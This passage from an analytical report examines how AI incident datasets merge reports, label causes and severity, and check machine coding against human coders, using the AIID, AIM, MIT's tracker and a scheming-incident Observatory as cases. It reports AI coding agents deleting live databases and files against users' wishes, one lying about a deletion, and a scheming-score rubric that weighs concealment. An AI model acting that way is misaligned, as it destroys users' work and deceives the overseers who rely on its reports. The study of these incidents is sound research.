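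A filter that merges records with the same day, actor, target and event type often merges separate events. If police in Lagos arrest protesters at a morning march and again at an evening vigil, the filter deletes one of the two events. It also ignores place, so arrests in Lagos and Abuja on the same day become one event if both records have Nigerian police as the actor and Nigerian protesters as the target. The filter also misses real duplicates. If a story gives the wrong day for the arrests, or the software codes them as an assault, the filter keeps that record as a second event.

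The rule makes sense for diplomacy, since one government rarely condemns another twice in a day. It works worst during wars and waves of protest, when similar events happen several times a day. It deletes more real events on busier days, which makes peaks look smaller than they were.

Joshi's lecture slides, *Global Database of Event, Language and Tone*, compare several merging rules on GDELT's protest data. Joshi tried them because GDELT had 59,422 protests in India in 2016, while ACLED had 9,600 and ICEWS 8,500. The table shows how the rules changed the records for 2020. Each of the last two rows starts from the result in the "any date" row.

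| Records merged if they share | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| (no merging) | 48,693 | 218,947 |
| Web address, date, place and event type | 31,140 | 148,861 |
| Web address, place and event type, on any date | 30,898 | 148,020 |
| Actors, date, place and event type | 17,920 | 84,825 |
| Actors, place and event type, on any date | 12,860 | 46,153 |

The rule that uses actors, date, place and event type is close to a one-a-day filter with place added. The last rule ignores the date, which removes another 28% of the records in India and 46% in the United States. In 2020, people in many American cities protested night after night, and this rule counts a whole summer of protests by the same actors in one place as a single event. For India, the rule gives a total closer to those of the other datasets, but the six-report example shows that a similar total doesn't mean the reports were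 merged correctly. Joshi lists a manual check of the results as a next step.

Combining whole datasets is harder still, because their makers may code the same event differently. MELTT, a tool that Donnay and colleagues built for conflict data, matches records by location, time and type of event. The user decides how far apart in space and time two matching records may be. When Zhang and colleagues combined the AIID with AIAAIC to build their test set, they used text similarity to find overlapping entries and then reviewed them by hand.

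### AIM's ten nearest summaries

AIM merges reports in two rounds. First, Event Registry groups articles into events. Then software turns each new event's summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to select ten existing summaries for o3-mini to check for a match.

This design is better than a threshold alone because a language model can detect that two similar summaries are about different users, or that a story about an investigation concerns an accident already in the data. In the six-report example, it could in principle identify all three incidents correctly.

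But the model can do so only if the right event is among the ten. AIM has nearly 20,000 entries, and a new story about a deepfake investment scam, for example, may closely resemble far more than ten of them. The model also depends on what the summaries include. If neither of two summaries names the victim, the model may be unable to tell the scams apart.

It is also unclear whether the model merges only reports of the same event or also reports of similar events. The OECD writes that "similar events are grouped" and that the model assesses whether events "can be clustered together". The December entry that combined a Samsung robot, Chinese proposals on emotional attachment and an arms maker's military robots looks like a false merge, though Event Registry may have grouped those articles before AIM received them. The OECD's description gives no error rate for this step.

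The four-day window makes false splits more likely. Within the window, AIM adds new articles to an event through Event Registry's grouping. After that, a new article has to enter as part of a new event, and AIM can connect it to the old one only by comparing summaries. The OECD itself says this will probably fail. One likely reason is that later articles are about a lawsuit, a fine or an apology, while AIM's summary of the original event was written the day the event was added and doesn't mention them.

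The AIID follows the opposite rule, that a later stage of an event is not a new event. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation. The editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident. Under that rule, the Australian plan for an AI regulator, which AIM listed as an incident in November, would be treated as a response to the breach in June.

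These false splits probably inflate the number of serious incidents more than the number of trivial ones. A fatal crash can return to the news with the inquest, the charges, the trial and the verdict, and each return could create another entry in AIM, whereas most people forget a chatbot's silly answer within a day. A longer window would help, but the OECD chose four days to capture the peak of media coverage, and some court cases take years.

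### From 895 posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe their merging in much more detail than the OECD does. The scoring model had written a one- or two-sentence summary of each post. Software compared the words in these summaries, giving more weight to rare words, and grouped posts whose summaries had an average similarity of at least 0.45. This reduced the 895 posts to 809 clusters.

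Posts about the same case can use very different words, for instance when one person quotes the original post and another analyses it. The researchers therefore also merged clusters that mentioned the same product and the same type of action, such as Claude and deleting data, if their posts fell within 60 days of each other and had an average similarity of at least 0.15. This similarity threshold is much lower than the first because a shared product and action are already evidence of a match. This step produced 119 more merges and left 690 clusters.

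The last step was a review of every group with three or more posts. The paper calls this review manual, but its list of software includes Claude Opus 4.6 for the task. The review merged two groups about an OpenClaw agent that had publicly shamed a programmer for rejecting its code, which removed one incident. It also split the six Claude deletions into separate incidents, which added five, and did the same with a group of five posts about Replit, which added four. The total rose by eight to 698.

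Chained merging had put the Claude deletions in one group. If A matches B and B matches C, the software groups all three even if A and C don't match. The 60-day limit applied to each pair of clusters, not to the whole group, so a deletion in December could join one in January, which could join one in February. The resulting group ran from December 27 to March 4. The reviewers were right to split it, because the posts describe different users, files and technical faults.

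Chaining does far more damage in a larger dataset. In early experiments for RiskNet, it put more than 260,000 reports into a single cluster, nearly as many as the 264,776 in the finished dataset. Zhang and colleagues then allowed a report to join a cluster only if it matched every report already there, which reduced the largest cluster to 151 reports.

The stricter rule causes false splits because one missed match keeps a report out of its cluster. On a test set with 351 true incidents, it produced 476 clusters, or 36% too many. Even so, the method scored 0.895 out of 1 on a measure that pairs each true incident with a cluster and averages how well they overlap. If the same excess applies to all 54,386 incidents in RiskNet, the true number is about 40,000.

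### What the Observatory's review could find

Going by the published numbers, the Observatory's review can have missed at most 45 false merges. Merging removed 197 posts (895 minus 698). The OpenClaw email case accounts for 111 of them, and eight other large groups that the reviewers confirmed or corrected account for 41, which leaves 45. If all 45 were wrong, the total would be 743 instead of 698.

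The review was much less able to catch false splits. At least 644 of the 698 incidents are based on a single post, and the reviewers looked only at groups of three or more. If two people posted about the same failure in different words, and the product was not among the 20 the software could recognise, the posts would stay separate and the reviewers would not see them.

A pairwise test of the Observatory's merging could also easily mislead. The 112 posts about the email case make 6,216 pairs, about 97% of all the pairs in the final groups, so a program that merged only those posts and missed every other duplicate would have a pairwise recall of about 97%. A useful test would also report how many incidents the program merged correctly, counting a case with two posts the same as one with 112.

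### Five incidents from one week in July

Replit is a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software for users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count each of the five Replit posts as a separate incident and describe them as follows.

| Date of post | What the post describes |
|---|---|
| October 21, 2025 | Deletion of a company's live database during a code freeze |
| December 2, 2025 | A round-up of destructive actions by several AI agents |
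| December 21, 2025 | A later report of the database deletion |
| December 29, 2025 | Deletion of a codebase during a test run, and a lie about it |
| January 22, 2026 | A follow-up report of the codebase deletion |

On these descriptions alone, the list contains two incidents and a round-up. The December 21 and January 22 posts are later reports of incidents already in the list, so counting them separately is a false split. The round-up isn't an incident. One of the actions it covers, by Google's Antigravity coding tool, may already be in the total, because the Observatory has a separate group of seven posts about Antigravity deleting a user's drive.

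The database deletion is also too old for the study, which covers posts from October 12, 2025 onwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, and dates the event to July 18, 2025. Nolan (2025) reported it in Fortune on July 23, in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Unless there was a second, similar incident at Replit, the October post described a three-month-old event.

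The codebase deletion is also probably the same event. One of the five reports the AIID attaches to Incident 1152 has the headline "Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It" and places the deletion "during a test run". These details match the December 29 post. The five posts may therefore contain no new Replit incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues knew of the original case, because they cite it as an example of a failure that came to light on X.

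Chained merging had produced both the Claude group and the Replit group, and the reviewers split both into individual posts. This was correct for the Claude group but not for the Replit group. In each case they took the long span of dates as confirmation that the software had made a false link. Yet they kept 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory as one incident, although those posts spanned 90 days, almost as long as the 93 days of the Replit posts. Keeping them together may well be correct, since people keep reposting a good story, but the same reasoning applies to the Replit posts.

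The five incidents are less than 1% of the 698, and they don't exaggerate the rise the study found. One of the posts is from the first month and none are from the last, so leaving them out would make the rise very slightly steeper. The cause is more worrying than the size of the error, because the software compared the posts only with one another and so could not detect that the first post in a group was about an event from before the study began. Checking each group against the AIID would have caught this case. For cases that never reached the news, the scoring model would have to look for the date of the failure rather than rely on the date of the post.

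### A test in which every report has a match

Russo and colleagues tested whether software could help the AIID's editors assign reports to incidents, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the database. Their program computes embeddings of each report and of every incident's title and description, then ranks the incidents by similarity to the report. They trained it on three-quarters of the reports and tested it on 475 others.

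The best model ranked the right incident in its top three 98.2% of the time and in its top ten 99.0%. Judging by the paper's other ranking scores, the right incident came first in about 95% of cases. When the model had only the reports' titles and not their text, the top-three figure fell to 77.2%. An older method based on matching words reached 58.4%.

These results probably overstate the program's accuracy a little. AIID editors write an incident's description after reading its reports, which may include the report being tested. A new incident, with a description based on one early story, would be harder to match. The program also chose from only 815 incidents, far fewer than AIM has.

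A more important limit is that every report in the test belonged to an incident on the list. The program always ranks the listed incidents, even when none of them is the right match. If a second can of bear spray burst in another Amazon warehouse tomorrow, the program would very likely rank the 2018 accident first. A person or another program would then have to decide that the new report matches no listed incident and open a new one. The test doesn't include this decision, which determines whether the incident count goes up.

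Russo and colleagues designed the program to help editors, who would make that decision themselves. The test suits this purpose but doesn't show that software could do the whole job. The AIID had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, so roughly one report in five was the first about its incident, which suggests how often the decision comes up.

The effect of merging errors on the incident count depends on the ratio of follow-up reports to first reports. Suppose a program wrongly opens a new incident for 5% of follow-up reports and wrongly attaches 5% of first reports to an existing incident. In the AIID data, it would create about 150 false incidents and lose about 41 real ones, making the total 13% too high. In the Observatory, which has 698 first reports and only 197 follow-ups, the same program would create about 10 false incidents and lose about 35 real ones, making the total nearly 4% too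 low. A burst of press coverage can also change the bias within a single dataset by adding follow-up reports.

### Keeping the reports

The political scientists Cook and Weidmann (2019) argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that researchers should publish and analyse event data as individual reports, not only as merged events. They show the benefits with simulations and a database of protests in autocracies. Merging hides disagreements between reports, such as whether 24 or 54 workers were injured, which a researcher who has the reports can take into account. Van Baalen and Höglund (2026), in *eventreport*, provide software for combining reports into events under different rules, so a user can check whether a finding depends on the rule.

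Report-level data let other people check and redo the grouping, though anyone who wants a count still has to decide which reports belong together. The AIID and AIM both list the reports behind each entry. An outsider can find the Replit error only because Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the posts in the groups they split. They don't describe the posts in the groups of two, which the review skipped.

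## Assigning causes, categories and severity

After merging the reports, a coder labels each incident with its cause, the kind of harm and how serious the harm was. Claims about which kinds of AI failure are becoming more common are usually based on counts of these labels.

Labels go wrong for four reasons, and the warehouse accident could produce an example of each. The reports may lack a necessary fact, such as how autonomous the machine was. The model may use a word's everyday meaning instead of the codebook's definition, for instance by treating every robot as an AI system. The codebook may be vague, so that a question about how many people were "hurt" has two defensible answers, 24 and 54. The form may allow only one label, which would force a choice between a robot's error and careless storage even if both contributed. A better model helps mainly with misread definitions, because the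 other errors come from the reports, the codebook or the form.

### Facts missing from the reports

Press stories rarely explain how an AI system failed, because journalists seldom have access to the system. Paeth and colleagues, who drew on more than 750 incidents in the AIID, describe reports of self-driving car accidents with so little technical detail that editors can't tell one failure from another. Some of the missing facts exist but are out of the editors' reach. Others are lost, for example because a company's logs never recorded them. Compulsory reporting would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

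Dates can be just as uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the discriminatory algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Causes are even harder to establish, because calling AI the cause of a harm means claiming that the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and news stories seldom contain the evidence for that.

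Paeth and colleagues compare two sets of labels that people have applied to parts of the AIID. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, covers 214 incidents and separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It was often difficult to know whether intangible harm had occurred or only might have. Revising the definitions and examples reduced disagreement between coders but didn't eliminate it.

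The second set covers 188 incidents and records each system's goals, methods and technical failures. Its coders mark each fact as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage that supports it, so a later editor with better information can upgrade the label. This approach is better for counting causes because readers can leave out the guesses. The MIT tracker uses a cruder version, giving each incident a single confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

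A language model may fill in a field even when the reports omit the fact it asks for. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, label 17 AIID incidents by place, company, people affected and class of harm. GPT-4 was generally accurate about where an incident happened but sometimes gave the wrong home city for the company, a detail reporters have little reason to include. It placed the chatbot company Chai Research in "Silicon Valley" instead of Palo Alto. The researchers also marked "Stanford" as the wrong city for Stanford University, but the university's postal address is in Stanford, so the mistake may be in their answer key.

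Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with two worked examples and reasons, and a version that added an instruction to act as three experts who vote. The third version came closest to the team's own manual labels. Two specialists then scored labels out of 10 without knowing who or what had produced them. GPT-4 averaged 7.73 on 11 incidents and the team averaged 7.17 on nine. The gap is small, and GPT-4 may have had easier incidents, since the two averages cover different numbers of them.

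The specialists' comments are more informative than their scores. They found typing errors, wrong locations and a lack of consensus about classes of harm in the team's manual labels, which the study had used as the correct answers when it measured GPT-4's accuracy. They also often criticised GPT-4 for not predicting an incident's potential impact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the articles may not have contained that information, in which case leaving it out was correct.

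### Words and definitions

Language models learn the everyday meanings of words such as "incident", "harm" and "protest" in training, but codebooks often define these words more narrowly. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) tested whether models follow the narrower definitions, using three datasets that political scientists had coded by hand. BFRS covers political violence in Pakistan, the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) covers protests in the United States, and the Manifesto Project labels sentences from party manifestos by policy. The models received the whole codebook with each text and had to return one label.

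| Dataset | Categories | Always choosing the commonest category | Best model, untrained | Best model, trained on coded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS | 12 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CCC | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over the categories with more weight for common ones. On the American protests, the best untrained model did only moderately better than a program that answered "protest" every time. Training helped most on the Pakistani data, where Halterman and Keith had nearly 21,000 coded examples, far more expert labels than any AI incident dataset has.

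Seven tests help explain the low scores. Three easy ones checked whether a model returned only labels from the codebook and recognised definitions and examples copied from it. Three of the four models did well on these, but all four changed some labels when the categories appeared in a different order.

In a harder test, the researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the text discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the text. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present. The two models tested did poorly. The researchers also replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1", and then shuffled the real names among the definitions. Neither change should affect a model that follows the definitions, but both models got worse, which means they had been relying on the names.

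In outputs read by hand, one model labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labelled a demonstration a "rally" because that word appeared in the first sentence, an error similar to those made by older dictionary-based systems.

These were small models from 2024 that could run on a gaming computer, and current models follow long instructions far better. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well AIM or the Observatory codes today. The tests are still useful because they are inexpensive to run, and four of the seven need no expert labels. The published accounts of AIM, the MIT tracker and the Observatory don't mention any of these tests. The OECD could, for example, swap the names "incident" and "hazard" in its prompt and check whether the labels swap too. AIM's treatment of smuggled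 chips as AI systems suggests the check would be worthwhile.

### Gaps in the codebook

A model that follows the codebook perfectly will still produce bad data if the codebook is incomplete. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared four definitions of a protest. ACLED requires at least three participants and excludes violence by them, whereas the CCC has no minimum and includes violent and online protests. Angry young people smashing shop windows may therefore count as a protest in one dataset but not in another. Neither dataset is wrong, because the definition should depend on what the researcher wants to find out.

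Human coders tend to expose gaps in a definition by asking questions that researchers then have to settle, such as whether a strike counts as a protest. A language model given only the word "protest" returns plausible labels, so researchers may never notice that they haven't decided what counts.

Halterman and Keith simulated the consequences of an incomplete codebook, using 10,000 machine-labelled documents and 1,000 expert labels. In the simulation, peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones lowered it sharply, and the aim was to measure the effect of the peaceful ones. When the codebook excluded violent protests, a standard statistical correction based on the expert labels recovered the true effect. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the estimate was wrong however accurate the model was, because the experts were following the same incomplete codebook. Comparing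 a model's labels with experts' labels can't reveal an omission in the codebook they share.

Halterman and Keith suggest testing whether a codebook is complete by checking that two experts, working separately and using only the codebook, agree almost perfectly. The AI incident codebooks haven't reached that standard. Agreement was 0.70 between the Observatory's two experts and only 0.31 on severity between the two reviewers in MIT's pilot, though incomplete reports may explain part of the disagreement. MIT also found that models had difficulty distinguishing the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Adding clarifications to the prompt reduced the errors, so at least some of the fault was in the codebook.

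The Observatory's prompt, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues publish in full, contains contradictory instructions. The rubric gives a claim with no transcript or other evidence a score of 2, but a later instruction gives any post without a transcript a 0. Both scores are below the pass mark of 5, so this contradiction alone doesn't change the count. But the paper also lists a case that passed even though the post, as described there, contained no transcript, only what appears to be a genuine email exchange. The prompt defines a transcript as a "screenshot or share URL", so a picture of an email may have qualified.

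### One label where two apply

The MIT tracker assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains. Suppose somebody deliberately gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse. The incident fits both "Discrimination & Toxicity" and "Malicious Actors", but the model can assign only one. If a revised prompt later makes the model pick the other, one category will shrink and the other will grow, even though the incidents haven't changed. MIT suggests scoring the relevance of every category instead.

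Halterman and Keith avoided this problem by removing protest stories with more than one type of event. Their scores on the CCC data therefore cover only the simpler stories, but a real dataset has to include the others.

Allowing several labels per record describes an incident more faithfully, but coders can disagree about which labels apply. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used a model to classify responses to AI incidents, such as investigations and court cases, and let each record have several labels. Two people then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. Each person gave a record about four labels on average. Of the 1,417 labels that at least one of them applied, both applied 931 (66%). Each person agreed more with the model than with the other person. Because a record can have several labels, the category percentages also add up to more than 100%, so readers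 can't treat them as shares of a whole.

Another solution is to let coders decline to assign a category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on 6,639 incidents, using a taxonomy of 20 security risks plus "out of scope". Without that option, the models would have had to classify a biased hiring tool as a software vulnerability. According to the study, its counts are still less reliable for the categories that depend on 342 news-style summaries than for those that depend on security reports.

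### Rating severity

Severity is hard to rate because reports may omit the extent of the harm and the codebook has to define words such as "significant". Mylius checked a sample of the tracker's early ratings and found that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents appeared to differ from a human's by one or two points. Differences were more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in those that depend on numbers. A few ratings differed by much more, in some cases because the reports were sparse or inconsistent.

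MIT warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow band of the scale. This distorts trends more than individual ratings. A model that never goes above 4 on a five-point scale would be only one point off on the worst incidents, but its count of incidents rated 5 would be zero every year, even if the real number doubled.

MIT also reports that models occasionally invent details. In the tracker's original design, an invented injury would have been hard to catch because the second call, which rated severity, didn't include the reports.

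The OECD bases AIM's severity ratings, like the rest of its metadata, on three articles selected by outlet ranking, which favours popular outlets over detailed ones. A local paper's report with a hospital's figures could easily be left out in favour of a national paper's short summary. The vote on whether the event is an incident uses all the articles, so the label and the severity rating can come from different accounts.

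AIM also generates the metadata only once, when it adds the event. If a cyclist dies two weeks after a collision with a self-driving car, AIM may still list an injury. Because deaths and lasting damage often become clear late, this practice probably understates the severity of the worst incidents, although early reports can also exaggerate harm.

The Observatory rates harm separately from scheming. Its prompt defines seven levels of harm, from none to catastrophic, but the output format in the same prompt accepts only five, omitting "very low" and "catastrophic". The lack of a "catastrophic" option hasn't mattered, since the researchers found no catastrophes. But "very low" covers behaviour that needed no repair, which must be common among minor acts of disobedience, and the model has to record such cases as either no harm or low harm.

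### When a coding agent deletes files

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project, and the agent deletes files that the user wanted to keep. If the agent misread the request, this was a misunderstanding. If the user had told it not to delete anything and it deleted the files anyway, it disobeyed. If it also hid the deletion in pursuit of some aim of its own, it was scheming. The user loses the same files in all three cases, and a screenshot may not show which of them happened.

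Shaffer Shane and colleagues use a single scale from 0 to 9 for such cases. The table applies their rubric to this example.

| What the post shows | Probable score |
|---|---|
| The agent clearly misunderstood the request | 1 |
| Part of the exchange, in which the user may have approved the deletion | 3 |
| Part of the exchange, in which deliberate disobedience is the likelier explanation | 5 |
| Strong evidence that the agent deleted the files against the user's wishes | 6 |
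| Strong evidence that it also concealed the deletion | 7 |
| Strong evidence of a serious, planned series of steps, with concealment | 8 |

A score of 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour, and no incident received one. A score of 5 means that something like scheming is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. The scale therefore measures both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour, so a well-documented minor incident and a poorly documented act of deception can both score 5.

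Even a full transcript may not show why an agent failed. If the agent deleted files despite a clear ban, it may have ignored the ban or lost track of it in a long session. Users often ask the agent for an explanation, and it "admits" to breaking the rules. But the model generates this admission afterwards, and it may be only a plausible reply to an angry question. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise similar caution about the reasoning that models write before they act, because it doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

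They acknowledge that the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is "inherently blurred". They add that limited ability may explain some of the most harmful cases, including deleted databases and an outage at Amazon's cloud business, better than scheming does.

In one of the paper's cases, an AI coding tool wiped a user's drive after it "misinterpreted", in the paper's word, an instruction to clear a cache. A clear misunderstanding should score 1, yet the case is among the 698 incidents, so it must have scored at least 5. The prompt allows either score. It excludes ordinary errors, but it gives deleting valuable data as an example of misalignment, and it defines misalignment broadly enough to include a single action that the user didn't ask for.

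A post can score 5 on the rubric only if an ordinary error is the less plausible explanation. The researchers can reply that they count "scheming-related" incidents rather than scheming, and that an agent which destroys data against its user's wishes is worth recording whatever the reason. That is a sensible basis for a dataset, but the codebook would need to drop the condition about ordinary error. To measure scheming, it would need to require concealment. The current codebook does neither, so the model has to decide case by case.

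### Moving the cut-off

There were 516 incidents that scored 5, 152 that scored 6, 29 that scored 7 and one that scored 8. The total therefore depends heavily on the cutoff score the researchers choose.

| Lowest score counted | Incidents | Share of the 698 | What the number could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% | A list of leads, and a rough count of plausible public complaints about AI systems acting against people's wishes or deceiving them |
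| 6 | 182 | 26% | A claim that such behaviour occurs in ordinary use with strong evidence, mostly on a small scale |
| 7 | 30 | 4% | Case studies of the most worrying behaviour, few enough for people to investigate one by one |

None of the three numbers is a count of proven scheming. They also don't give a rate, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many sessions had no problems.

Three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum for inclusion, so small scoring errors can change the total substantially. If the model scored a fifth of these one point too high, correcting the errors would remove about 103 incidents and leave 595. Correcting scores that were too low would add incidents, but the published distribution starts at 5, so readers can't tell how many posts narrowly missed the cutoff.

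A higher cut-off is not necessarily more accurate, because the researchers usually keep the highest-scoring post when several describe the same incident. Most incidents have only one post, but an incident with ten has ten chances of a generous score. If the published distribution uses these scores, famous cases are more likely to reach 7 than obscure ones with equally good evidence.

According to the prompt, scores of 7 to 9, added up over time, should be a reliable indicator of trends. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead emphasise a nearly fivefold rise in monthly incidents scoring 5 or more. They had a practical reason, since only 30 incidents in five months scored 7 to 9, and six a month is too few to show anything but a large change. The scoring model also rates misalignment, covertness and harm separately for every post. Publishing those ratings for all 698 incidents would let readers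 count concealed deletions separately from careless ones, though each rating would need its own check against human judgement.

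## Testing the machine against human coders

Researchers can check a dataset's machine-coded labels by having people code some of the same material. This takes far less work than coding everything by hand, but the test is easy to get wrong, and most mistakes make the model seem more accurate than it is.

A sound test begins with a random sample of the material the model will code. At least two people label the sample separately, using the model's codebook and without seeing the model's answers. The researchers measure how well these people agree before having them settle their differences to produce a gold standard. They then compare the model's labels with the gold standard on items that were not used to write the prompt.

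Once two coders have discussed a case, nobody can measure how much they originally disagreed. Coders who see the model's answer first may also accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to decide which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. Two researchers then recorded whether they agreed with the model's classifications, working independently of each other. Seeing those classifications first may have raised the agreement between the model and the researchers' consensus. Even so, that agreement was 0.76 on a chance-corrected scale, below the human reference level. The researchers then tightened the prompt and applied it to all the incidents.

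### Measuring agreement on a scale

For labels without an order, such as types of risk, the simplest measure is the share of items on which two coders chose the same label. On an ordered scale, this measure treats ratings of 3 and 4 as just as far apart as ratings of 0 and 4. MIT and the Observatory therefore used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

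The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two coders' ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all pairings of a rating by the first coder with a rating by the second, regardless of item. It is how much the coders would disagree if they kept their usual mix of high and low ratings but assigned them at random. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

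In this made-up example, an expert and two models rate the severity of five incidents from 0 to 4.

| Incident | Expert | Model X | Squared difference | Model Y | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average (observed disagreement) | | | 0.4 | | 3.4 |
| Expected disagreement | | | 3.2 | | 3.4 |
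| QWK | | | 0.875 | | 0 |

Both models match the expert on three of five incidents. Model X is off by one point on the other two, while Model Y gives the highest rating to an incident in which the expert saw no harm. That single error reduces its QWK to 0.

QWK can mislead when nearly all the items deserve the same rating. Suppose an expert places nine of ten incidents in a high-risk tier and one in the tier below. A model does the same but chooses a different incident for the lower tier. They agree on eight of the ten incidents, yet the QWK is −0.11, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance. With so little variation, the coders would agree on most incidents by chance, and only the two they disagree on are informative.

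### MIT's ten incidents

MIT tested its tracker in a pilot study published in June 2026. The sample was 10 incidents from the AIID, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and classified each incident separately, following the instructions given to the model and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which MIT compared with the answers of eight models. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4, was the model the tracker used at the time.

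Agreement between the reviewers was low, with a QWK of 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act. MIT suggests that differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement all contributed. The table shows how the models did with the original prompt, measured against the reviewers' agreement with each other.

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Models' agreement with the consensus |
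|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 (10 types of harm per incident) | Several models met or exceeded the human level |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four of the eight models scored below chance |
| Cause | 30 (three questions per incident) | All eight exceeded the human level |
| Risk domain (7 categories) | 10 | Most were close to the human level |
| Risk subdomain (24 categories) | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

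The four models that scored below chance on the EU AI Act were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma was also among the three models that did best on severity, so a good result on one taxonomy doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. With only ten incidents, a couple of disagreements can produce a negative, or below-chance, QWK. The errors had no strong direction, with 43% too high and 57% too low.

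MIT responded by revising the prompt. A language model proposed five clarifications, and MIT tested each one separately and then all five together. Claude Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt performed best, and MIT reports that it matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies.

The same ten incidents were used to identify the models' mistakes, write the clarifications, choose among six new prompts, choose the model and produce the final score. A prompt selected this way can fit those ten cases without being better in general. The results show a small sign of chance. With the original prompt, Opus was marginally below the human level on subdomains. The clarifications concerned only the EU AI Act, yet with them Opus reached the human level on subdomains too. A different answer on one incident would be enough to explain the improvement.

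Ten incidents also give an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 7 out of 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The table shows 95% Wilson confidence intervals for a model that gets 70% right in samples of different sizes.

| Incidents coded | Correct | Plausible range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

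The 100 severity ratings provide less evidence than ratings of 100 separate incidents would, because they come from the same ten sets of reports. A reviewer who misread one report could get several ratings wrong. Many of the ratings were also probably easy, since few incidents cause ten types of harm.

Choosing incidents by domain ensured that the sample covered every domain, but the results therefore don't estimate the tracker's accuracy on the whole AIID. A domain with a handful of incidents makes up one-tenth of the sample, and a domain with hundreds might make up the same share.

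MIT acknowledges most of these problems. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and qualifies its main result with "on this pilot sample". Its closing section less carefully describes the tracker as having "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", although the pilot measured agreement rather than accuracy. On severity, the human baseline was two experts who agreed only a little better than chance.

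MIT plans a study of more incidents, including a set of human-reviewed cases not used to write the prompts, and intends to reclassify the whole AIID with the new model and prompts. It hadn't published results by late November 2026. At that time, MIT described the model's agreement with expert consensus on one page of its tracker as comparable to agreement between two experts, and added "article forthcoming". The tracker's main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still warned that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed".

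### Did Claude beat the Observatory's experts?

The Observatory's test was larger. Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked 52 posts, some they considered examples of each behaviour they were looking for and some they considered irrelevant. Two experts scored every post from 0 to 9. The gold standard was the average of their scores, except that they discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points.

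The experts' scores agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.70. Scores from Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, agreed with the gold standard at 0.77, averaged over three runs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that this "exceeded human-human agreement". They tried averaging the scores of two models, but no pair did better than Opus alone, so they used a single Opus score for each post.

The two figures aren't comparable, because the 0.70 measures agreement between two experts and the 0.77 measures agreement between a model and the average of two experts' scores. An average is a better target than one expert's scores because when one expert scores a post too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. Any competent coder will therefore agree more with the average than with either expert.

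It is possible to calculate how much more, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't do so. Suppose two experts' scores have a correlation of r, and a third coder's scores have the same correlation with each of theirs. If each coder's scores have a variance of 1, the average of the experts' scores has a variance of (1 + r)/2. The third coder's covariance with that average is still r. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

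r ÷ √((1 + r)/2)

For r = 0.70, this gives 0.76. A third expert no better than the first two would have scored about that against the gold standard, and Opus scored 0.77.

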